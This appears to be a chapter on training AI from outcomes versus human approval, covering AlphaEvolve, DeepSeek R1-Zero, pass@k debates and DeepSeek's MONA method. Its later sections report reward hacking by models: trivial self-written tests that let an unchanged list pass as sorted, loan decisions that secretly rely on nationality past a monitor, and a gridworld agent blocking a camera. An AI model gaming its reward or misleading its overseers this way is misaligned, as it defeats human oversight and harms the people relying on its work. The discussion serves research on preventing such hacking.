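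*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* reports that, across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best published multiplication method in 38 cases and improved on it in 14. Some of those earlier methods had already been found with computers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) has since built on the results with a method that uses the same number of multiplications as AlphaEvolve's but avoids complex numbers.

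For very large matrices, the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the best known upper bound on ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a program that researchers wrote to search for such bounds and then let AlphaEvolve modify. Each version's score was the bound it produced after running for about five hours on one graphics processor, which an expert could only have guessed from reading the code.

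Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, so the score that guided the search was only approximate, and a good score might have come from a rounding error. The researchers therefore converted the final solution to exact fractions and checked the bound again.

AlphaEvolve doesn't always beat people. In *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026), mathematicians used it on a counting problem and got weaker bounds than those in a 2024 paper. They had given it very little computing power, with programs running for at most two minutes. They also found it sensitive to how they defined the score, which the user has to choose.

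### Robots and forecasts

Practice is harder to arrange for a robot, because each attempt takes real time and someone may have to put the objects back afterwards. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a robot policy called π*0.6, which improved through its own attempts at jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso. People demonstrated the jobs, took control to correct mistakes, and marked whether attempts had succeeded. Although those marks are human judgements, Silver and Sutton would count them as grounded because people were judging finished attempts. Most adults can already fold laundry, so progress on these jobs is evidence that practice makes a robot faster and more reliable, but little evidence about whether it can exceed human ability.

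Developers have also trained language models to forecast events, with a reward that depends on what happened. People still write the questions and decide what counts as a yes. Suppose the model gives an event a probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A common reward is

1 − (p − y)²

If the event's true probability is q, the average reward works out as

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

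The model can only affect the last term, which is zero when p equals q. It therefore does best by reporting the true probability, even if every expert would have given a different number.

A single outcome, however, is a noisy measure of forecasting skill. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. The overconfident forecaster gets the higher reward whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Over 100 such independent questions, the accurate forecaster comes out ahead about 98% of the time. A fair comparison between a model and human forecasters needs similarly large samples.

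Developers can get many outcomes quickly by asking a model about past events, as long as it has not read the answers. Wrong forecasts about elections or share prices also hurt no one during training. But a forecast about the world in 2040 can't be rewarded until then, and a model that is good at forecasting next month's events might not be good at forecasting distant ones.

### What these successes have in common

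In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems" such as protein folding and reducing energy consumption. We can probably infer from the loop what structure a problem needs.

Training on outcomes requires a reward that can be checked, and defining one took some work even in Go. Under the usual human rules, the score is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with scoring rules that a computer can apply to any final position, and used Chinese rules for its matches.

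Learning from outcomes also requires attempts that take little time and compute. In Go, the reward comes only at the end of a game that may last hundreds of moves, and it does not show which moves decided the result. AlphaGo Zero could learn from this signal because it played millions of games. Delayed rewards become a serious problem when each attempt is also slow.

Running attempts in parallel solves only part of this. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games at 25,000 per round of training, which makes about 196 rounds, and each round used what the program had learned in earlier ones. If a health assistant tested six-week exercise plans on 25,000 people at a time, 196 rounds would take more than 22 years. A real assistant would start with a great deal of human knowledge and should need fewer rounds, but each round would still take six weeks, however many people took part.

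Finally, failed attempts must do little harm, because a learner has to try things that look bad to discover what its teachers underrate. AlphaGo Zero's first games were random, and throughout training the program added random noise to its choices so that it might try any legal move. Losing these games did no harm beyond using electricity. Robots are an intermediate case because their failed attempts can do minor damage, such as breaking a cup.

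Medicine usually meets the first condition, although slowly. Doctors can measure whether patients survive or recover, but people with the same illness differ so much that comparing two treatments takes many patients. The larger obstacle is that experiments can harm people. A doctor can't give patients treatments that seem worse just to find out whether one is better than it seems, and a program that experimented as freely as AlphaGo Zero would injure people long before it became useful.

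The most obvious obstacle to learning government policy from outcomes is that a policy can't be retried under the same conditions. A Go program can return to the same position and try another move, but a government that raises a tax can observe only what happened afterwards, in a year when much else changed too. Comparing regions helps with some policies, but much less with a war or a new constitution. Failed policies also harm the people living under them.

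Most failures in long research projects waste time and money without injuring anyone. But these projects are too slow and expensive to repeat many times, and there is often no agreed way to check whether the result was important. A five-year project that ends in a disappointing paper gives one weak signal about thousands of decisions. AlphaEvolve avoids this by working on a part of the research that can be scored and tested in hours, while mathematicians choose the problem and judge how important the answer is.

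Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could learn with fewer real-world trials if it built a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the consequences of its actions. A health assistant could then predict how a user's heart rate and sleep would respond to many plans before recommending one, and correct the model as real results came in. In Go, the simulator is exact because the rules define the game. A simulator of the human body would have to learn from plans that people had followed, and its predictions would be least reliable for the unusual plans that experts also find hard to judge.

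## Does reinforcement learning take language models beyond human text?

AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but a language model has usually been trained on human text before it is trained on outcomes, so its first attempts at a problem resemble what people would write about it. That can limit the model even if the reward is perfect. Suppose a health assistant's base model suggests two hard strength sessions a week only once in a million plans. A reward based on data from the user's watch would favour that plan, but if the assistant never suggests it during training, neither that reward nor an expert's approval can reinforce it. This limit comes from what the learner tries, so it is separate from Silver and Sutton's ceiling, which comes from how somebody scores those attempts.

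Reinforcement learning can't realistically start from random text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a language model has vastly more possible actions than a Go program, so random text would almost never earn a reward. Starting from human text makes the search feasible, but most attempts then stay close to that text.

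### Training on right answers alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built to test how far a model could get without human examples of reasoning. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of web pages and e-books. Developers often train a base model to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might restrict what the model explores. Guo and colleagues argue that the solutions people write often leave out the checking and rethinking that led to them.

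R1-Zero had to write out its reasoning and then give an answer. It received a reward if its mathematical answer matched the known one or its program passed the tests, and a further reward for using the right format. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

For each question, the model made 16 attempts. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compared them using this formula:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

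Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Ignoring the reward for format, if one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9 and that of each wrong attempt is about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. But if all 16 attempts are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The final score was well above the human competitors' average. The model's answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was rare early in training and became frequent after about step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which may explain part of that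 change.

The text used to train R1-Zero's base model may still have included similar reasoning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it contained a lot of mathematical reasoning and some web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. They therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for a version trained to follow instructions. Exposure to the output of reasoning models is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, people also write "wait" when they notice a mistake, so R1-Zero's use of the word may come from human text.

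### Why the released model used examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. For the model it released, R1, DeepSeek first prepared several thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most of the content came from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of its reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues call the motivation for using these examples "primarily product-driven", so R1 is not evidence that a model needs them to reason well.

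These are the scores at several stages, in per cent. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for secondary-school students.

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| Base model after imitating the examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Released R1, after further training | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

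The second model did worse at mathematics than R1-Zero. This is weak support for the hypothesis about human reasoning patterns, because the second model had started again from the base model and had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Training on a few thousand examples had raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, and Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap with R1-Zero to the small number of examples. The released R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on one competition and lower on the other, but the two models' training differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of human style.

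In a smaller experiment that better isolates the effect of a human preference, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when training a seven-billion-parameter model. The model's reasoning became easier to read, but its programming performance fell slightly, while its mathematical performance stayed about the same.

DeepSeek also used learned reward models to make R1 more helpful, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training. When it trained for longer on the helpfulness reward, the reward score kept rising while results on programming contests got worse. Gao and colleagues measured the same over-optimisation.

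### How much could the base model already solve?

R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% shows that the base model could already solve some of the problems. Training might have taught it to solve new ones, or only made it more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

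pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a problem 2% of the time. The chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, so it has about a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

A model can improve its ordinary accuracy, pass@1, while its pass@k gets worse for large k. Imagine a test with two problems. The base model solves each of them 2% of the time. Training raises its success on one problem to 80% but makes the other impossible for it. Average results would be:

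| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 50.0% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

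They also followed a seven-billion-parameter model during training on 2,000 mathematics problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On similar problems that Yue and colleagues had held back, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

A base model and its version trained with reinforcement learning mostly solved the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

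Yue and colleagues found other small exceptions. One of the six training algorithms they compared raised pass@256 from 67.2% to 67.7% on the training problems, and all six raised it slightly on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems where the base model already reached 96.2%. The evidence that training did little to expand the range of problems the models could solve is therefore stronger than the evidence that training always shrinks it.

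Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's solutions, did expand that range. Yue and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions. It clearly beat its base model however many attempts each was given, so a model of that size could learn to solve more problems. DeepSeek got a similar result with a 32-billion-parameter model, which solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME problems after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after imitating R1. In these experiments, a small model gained more by imitating a larger model trained on outcomes than by training on outcomes itself.

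### What does pass@k prove?

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts per problem on this test, but they also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one valid solution by the base model for five of six problems, and by the trained model for four of six. Guessing is a much smaller concern in programming, although human-written tests can also accept wrong programs.

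Failing all 256 attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. The model may still be able to solve some of the problems that training seemed to make unsolvable, but less often than before.

With unlimited attempts, the measure is meaningless, because a program that typed at random would eventually produce every proof. Yue and colleagues recognise this and limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. A computer with an answer key can realistically check a few hundred attempts, but that many are of little use to somebody who can't tell which answer is right. For that person, a rise in the success rate from 2% to 80% is close to a new ability, even if the base model could already solve the problem sometimes.

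Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's solutions were unusual for its base model. For two AIME problems, they measured how likely the base model was to generate each of 16 solutions by the trained model. The solutions resembled those the base model was most likely to write. This supports their view that training selected from existing approaches, but two problems are a very small sample.

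Yue and colleagues also studied a limited range of training. Their run lasted 450 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on a model with about 20 times as many parameters as the largest they tested. Each attempt ended with a single answer, so the model could not act, see a result and try something else. They suggest richer interaction with an environment as a possible remedy and cite Silver and Sutton's chapter in support. They conclude that current methods haven't achieved what reinforcement learning might, not that learning from outcomes can't work.

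### Habits that a model needs before training

Two models can respond differently to the same rewards. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained two models with three billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025). For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 because (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

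Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' reasoning:

- checking results
- abandoning an approach that isn't working
- setting intermediate goals
- working backwards from the target

Qwen already showed all four habits much more often than Llama. To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama on example solutions that showed these habits before starting reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when all the examples ended in wrong answers, so it had not simply learned the solutions. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless text did not help.

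When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning then made the model check its work and abandon failed approaches more often, and use the other two habits less often. The reward could strengthen a habit only if it appeared in a successful attempt.

The examples were Countdown solutions from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Gandhi and colleagues also tried continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text instead. They selected and processed the text to emphasise the four habits, and Llama again improved about as much as Qwen. So what a model learns through reinforcement learning depends partly on how people explain their reasoning in its training text.

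DeepSeek's early failures also show how much the starting model matters. Its first attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful gains on the AIME because the answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Guo and colleagues attribute the later success to larger base models. But size can't be the only factor, since their later experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B worked.

### Improving on random rewards

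If pretraining supplies most of the ability, a reward might need very little information to bring it out. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding answers at random still raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. In the paper's first version, rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised accuracy by 24.6 points.

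Random rewards favour no answer on average, so the improvement must have another cause. *Spurious Rewards* proposes that the cause is clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much a single update can change the probability of a word. Suppose the limit is 20% of the current probability in either direction. For a word that the model already picks 90% of the time, the upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 72% can have an effect. Random rewards can therefore raise the word's probability freely but lower it only so far. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already tended to do. For this model, that included reasoning in a style like computer code, which often led to correct answers.

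Other researchers suspect that the model had memorised parts of the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and in a study that used a clean set of problems, only correct rewards produced stable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

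Memorisation may not explain everything either. *Checking the Checkers* also cites a study that found gains in models outside the Qwen family. That study attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model and argues that the effect of clipping was too small to account for them. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so it is hard to say which explanation is right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that training with clipping and random rewards mostly changes how varied a model's answers are.

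Part of the apparent gain may come from a poor starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the original team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the starting scores in several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one. They argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained one given a few worked examples in its prompt.

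These findings make it risky to compare human judgement with outcomes by training a Qwen model and testing it on an old benchmark. A reward given without regard to the model's answers achieved almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones, so training on poor judgements could appear nearly as effective as training on an answer key. DeepSeek's main result is less vulnerable to this criticism. R1 also solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, which came out after the model was trained.

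*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to study what a model has learned at different points before reinforcement learning. Early versions of the model barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers. Later versions improved with these rewards but not with random ones. After more training on text, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems most useful at an intermediate stage, when the model has the necessary knowledge but can't yet use it reliably.

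### Can training create new abilities?

A model can't receive a reward for a solution it never produces, but it may be able to build that solution from steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will solve the whole problem in 0.032% of attempts, and has only about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training on simpler problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem in about 59% of attempts.

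*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this account with a theoretical argument and experiments. It concludes that training on solvable parts can produce chains of reasoning that the base model did not have. It also cites studies that used artificial tasks, including Countdown, to separate basic skills from combinations of them. In those studies, pass@k rose substantially after training, contrary to what Yue and colleagues found. Artificial tasks make it easier to tell which skills a model started with, but it is less clear how often real problems divide into parts that a developer can train and check separately.

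Other researchers think the training was too short or explored too little. *ProRL* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. R1-Zero's long training makes this plausible, but training for longer may not be enough on its own, since pass@256 fell steadily over the 450 steps that Yue and colleagues measured.

*BroRL* (2025) recommends more attempts at each problem during training. When a model makes only a few attempts, it may miss some correct solutions. Training then raises the probability of the solutions it found, which can lower the probability of those it missed. The paper proves that this effect shrinks as the number of attempts grows, and in a simulation a large enough number stopped correct solutions from losing probability. Yue and colleagues modestly increased the number of attempts, from 8 to 32.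 Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

The order of training problems may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. A model that never solves a hard problem can be rewarded for solving easier ones until it is able to solve the hard one.

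As of October 2026, researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning usually creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. The results on both sides are compatible, because training on a fixed set of problems can concentrate a model on approaches that already work, while training on well-chosen component skills can help it combine them in new ways. Most of the direct comparisons used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not hold for much larger models and longer training.

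Even if reinforcement learning never took a model beyond its base model, the model could still go beyond human text. A base model can combine familiar ideas in a way that nobody has written down, and reinforcement learning can make it produce that combination often. Competition problems can't show whether this has happened, because people already know the answers. An open mathematical problem with a proof checker is a better test, because a correct proof may be one that no person has found.

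## What is gained and lost when only approved plans are rewarded?

A proof checker is very hard to fool, but an AI system can earn many other measured rewards in ways its designers didn't want. Researchers call this reward hacking. Suppose a health assistant's reward is the rise in the user's weekly activity between the first week and the sixth. The assistant could advise the user to rest completely for the first week, so that ordinary walking in the sixth would count as a large improvement. It would then earn a high reward even though the user had barely benefited.

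An overseer who rated this advice in advance would probably give a week of rest a low score, even without noticing the trick. Judging plans in advance can therefore keep a system from learning hacks, but also from learning good plans that the overseer underrates. Google DeepMind's MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies on this approach to prevent hacks and accepts that the system may miss some good plans.

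### Agents that seek approval

MONA builds on the approval-directed agent, an idea Paul Christiano published in 2014. He imagined an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano recognised that Arthur's decisions could be no better than those the less able of the two could make.

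He thought this was worth accepting because mistakes would do less damage. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves aimlessly, and somebody soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might instead work against its users and hide the problem from them. A later essay, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, gives the example that an approval-directed agent would not lie to its supervisors, since they would not want it to, though it adds that this sounds much simpler than it is.

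The ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. He might take another route if the ratings accounted for the harm a collapse would do.

To address the limit on ability, Christiano proposed letting Arthur, the agent, help with the rating, so that each improvement in the agent also improves its overseer. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes this idea, which later developed into iterated amplification.

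### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected total of all later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's estimate of the action's future usefulness

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is short-sighted because each action is reinforced only by its own score, but the overseer can think as far ahead as they like when giving that score.

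Here are three pieces of advice for the user's first week, with invented numbers. The immediate reward is zero in every case.

| Advice for the first week | Overseer's estimate | Later measured reward | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks that will get longer | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Strength sessions that will get heavier | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Complete rest | 2 | 12 | 1 |

Ordinary training leads the assistant to recommend complete rest, because the later reward of 12 reinforces the advice that made it possible. MONA leads it to recommend the walks, because the overseer sees no good reason for complete rest, even if they don't realise that it would distort the measurement. But the overseer also sees no good reason for the strength sessions, so MONA doesn't lead the assistant to recommend those either, although they are the best plan. Ordinary training would have found that plan if the assistant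 had never come up with complete rest.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a diagram of causes and effects. An agent has an incentive to control anything that its action can affect and that in turn affects the reward it learns to maximise. Under ordinary training, the first week's advice affects the user's condition in every later week, which affects the later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control that condition. Under MONA, the agent learns to maximise only the current reward and the current approval, which removes this incentive. It still has an incentive to make its advice look good to the overseer.

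MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps and in which no single step is enough. It does not stop a chatbot from flattering its user in a single answer. The argument for using it anyway is that an agent has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in a single step, and less chance of reaching a situation that nobody understands.

Scoring each step does not by itself give this protection. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that "process supervision" once meant something close to MONA, but now usually means rewarding individual steps while still training the agent to maximise their sum. An agent trained that way can still learn a multi-step hack, because it can accept a slightly lower score now in return for a higher one later.

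### Two experiments with language models

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for each programming problem, then a program to pass them. A second copy of Gemini scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

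After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training was writing trivial tests. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. It then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. The model under ordinary training earned more measured reward, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests that it never saw. Ten repetitions of the experiment gave the same pattern.

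The second experiment used invented loan applications. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the recorded outcomes matched the applicant's nationality 100% of the time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality. It first had to summarise the application without mentioning nationality, with a penalty from a monitor if it did, and then decide from the summary alone. A decision that matched the record earned 1 point and any other lost 1, so the best average for a model that ignored nationality was

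0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA model reached about this level, and the model given ordinary training exceeded it. To check why, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's results became much worse, while the MONA model's results barely changed, so only ordinary training had produced decisions that relied on nationality. The monitor had not penalised either model much.

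In both experiments, the two methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could also reinforce the first. MONA still used a measured result to train the final program or decision. The experiments therefore show the danger of letting a measured result shape earlier decisions, but they don't compare a reward based purely on judgement with one based purely on outcomes.

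Filan also questioned why MONA had worked in the programming task. If the scorer rewarded only correctness, ten copies of an easy test would score as high as ten varied ones, and nothing in MONA would discourage the copying. Lindner agreed that the scorer probably also gave some credit for thoroughness, and said the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He defended the set-up as a fair imitation of a person who can't assess tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones odd. His defence is reasonable, but it means the result depends on the scorer rating the hack at least slightly below honest work at the first step.

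A penalty for long programs also helped. Without it, the model could have written the expected answer to each test into its program, a hack that takes only one step. It occasionally did this even with the penalty.

In the loan experiment, by contrast, the monitor's opinion mattered very little. The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results stayed broadly the same. MONA's protection came from cutting the link to the later reward. The first step also had no reward for a useful summary, and Lindner said the team was surprised that the method worked without one. He thought it worked because the applications were short and the model could repeat everything relevant. He would expect worse decisions with long documents and a limit on the summary, unless an overseer also rated how useful the summary was.

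### What poor foresight costs

Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of the overseer's forecasts in a small simulated world. An agent moves around a grid, usually four squares by four, that contains two boxes and a hole. It is supposed to push one box into the hole, at which point a camera sees the box and ends the task. But the agent gets a point for each box, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in.

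The researchers calculated approval from how well a policy that behaved as intended would do from each position, then added random noise to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. They varied the horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards could influence an action. A horizon of one step is MONA, and a horizon of 50 steps is ordinary training because it covers the whole task.

With perfect forecasts, the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. As the forecasts got noisier, the MONA agent failed to complete the task more often. A longer horizon made up for this because the agent could work out more for itself. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to discover the hack. Lindner told Filan that noise narrowed this range of horizons, though much less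 than he had expected.

Agents with very noisy approval hacked the reward more than agents with no approval signal did, though the agents with no signal needed a longer horizon to complete the task. So an overseer who can't forecast at all may do more harm by guessing than by giving no signal.

These results are encouraging about random mistakes, but a consistent mistake could be worse, as it was for the raters who all underrated strength training. Lindner called random noise "pretty benign", since it is unlikely to favour the particular sequence of moves a hack needs. An overseer with a consistent bias might favour one of those moves every time. He expected this to be rare but considered it an open question.

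In the same simulation, the agent could use a longer horizon before the hack appeared if it needed two or three boxes to block the camera. Developers usually won't know how complicated the easiest hack is, so they would have to be cautious about how long to make each step. Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the system could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not reverse. For example, an overseer might let a research agent work for an hour and then judge whether its approach is promising, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. He said RLHF as developers usually practise it is already close to MONA, because it optimises one response at a time.

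A shorter horizon is no guarantee of safety. Consider two paths with these rewards:

| Path | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| B | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts only the first reward takes path A, one that counts two rewards takes path B, and one that counts all three takes path A again. The first agent gets the best result by luck. An agent trained with MONA could also reach a hack by luck, if the step that makes the hack possible happens to look good in itself. Farquhar and colleagues think this is unlikely, and much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, but they could not prove that it never happens. MONA also does not remove a goal that a model acquired some other way.

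### Why better forecasts can bring hacking back

Simulating what would happen next is an obvious way to improve the approval, but it removed the protection in a further version of the loan experiment. The researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the copy to rely on nationality, even though the agent's later rewards still had no direct influence on the summary.

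The approval was supposed to measure whether a summary seemed useful to an overseer. Once it came from a simulated decision, it measured whether the summary led to a high score. A summary that enabled the hack led to a high score, so the approval reintroduced the later reward.

Farquhar and colleagues rank several sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
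|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this step | The agent learns only steps that would help the overseer |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | The agent misses good plans that the overseer can't follow |
| Outside forecasters, such as a prediction market, estimate the result | They may foresee a high reward without telling the overseer that it comes from a hack |
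| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases.

This ranking complicates attempts to raise the limit on performance by giving the judge better forecasts. A network trained on six-week results from thousands of users might correctly predict that strength training works better than most trainers believe. It might also predict that a week of complete rest leads to a large measured rise in activity. If the overseer passes on these predictions without asking why the numbers improve, the assistant learns the hack again.

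An overseer can make this mistake even without a computer. Filan raised with Lindner an objection from Richard Ngo, who had argued against short-sighted training in 2020. Ngo's example is an AI that writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well, and approves, without realising that it will sell well as propaganda for AI. The overseer has misjudged an outcome they only imagined, and their approval rewards the first step towards it.

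Lindner accepted that a system could score well this way but doubted that training would lead there, because every small step would have to win approval. Filan answered that training might, if the overseer can tell that a plan will produce good numbers but can't tell how. An overseer who foresees nothing gives the first step of a hack no credit, and one who understands the whole plan rejects it, so the danger comes from an overseer who understands only part of it. An AI setting up a company to earn money could be such a case, because the overseer can predict that the company will pursue profit without knowing how. Lindner agreed that the approval has to avoid this problem and said the team had no general solution.

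### Can the agent outperform its overseer?

Farquhar and colleagues write that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" for an agent trained with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. They still maintain that MONA can produce strongly superhuman systems. They prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval is a perfect forecast of the best play. For an imperfect expert, they rely on the policy improvement argument, which doesn't establish how much better than the expert the agent will be.

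A reader of the work asked the researchers why they don't let the overseer choose the actions. The trained agent might learn only to do what the overseer would have done, in which case the training adds nothing. It might learn useless actions that impress the overseer. Or it might find useful actions that the overseer would not have thought of, the result that would justify the method.

One of the developers replied that true performance had risen during training in both language-model tasks, which looked like the third result if the agent and the overseer had the same ability. But he acknowledged that in the programming task the agent, unlike the overseer, had instructions to behave like a bad programmer, to give it room to improve. He also acknowledged that some of the feedback came from running the programs and checking the loan decisions, not from the overseer's opinion. The experiments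 therefore show that agents can improve under MONA, but not that an agent can outperform its overseer.

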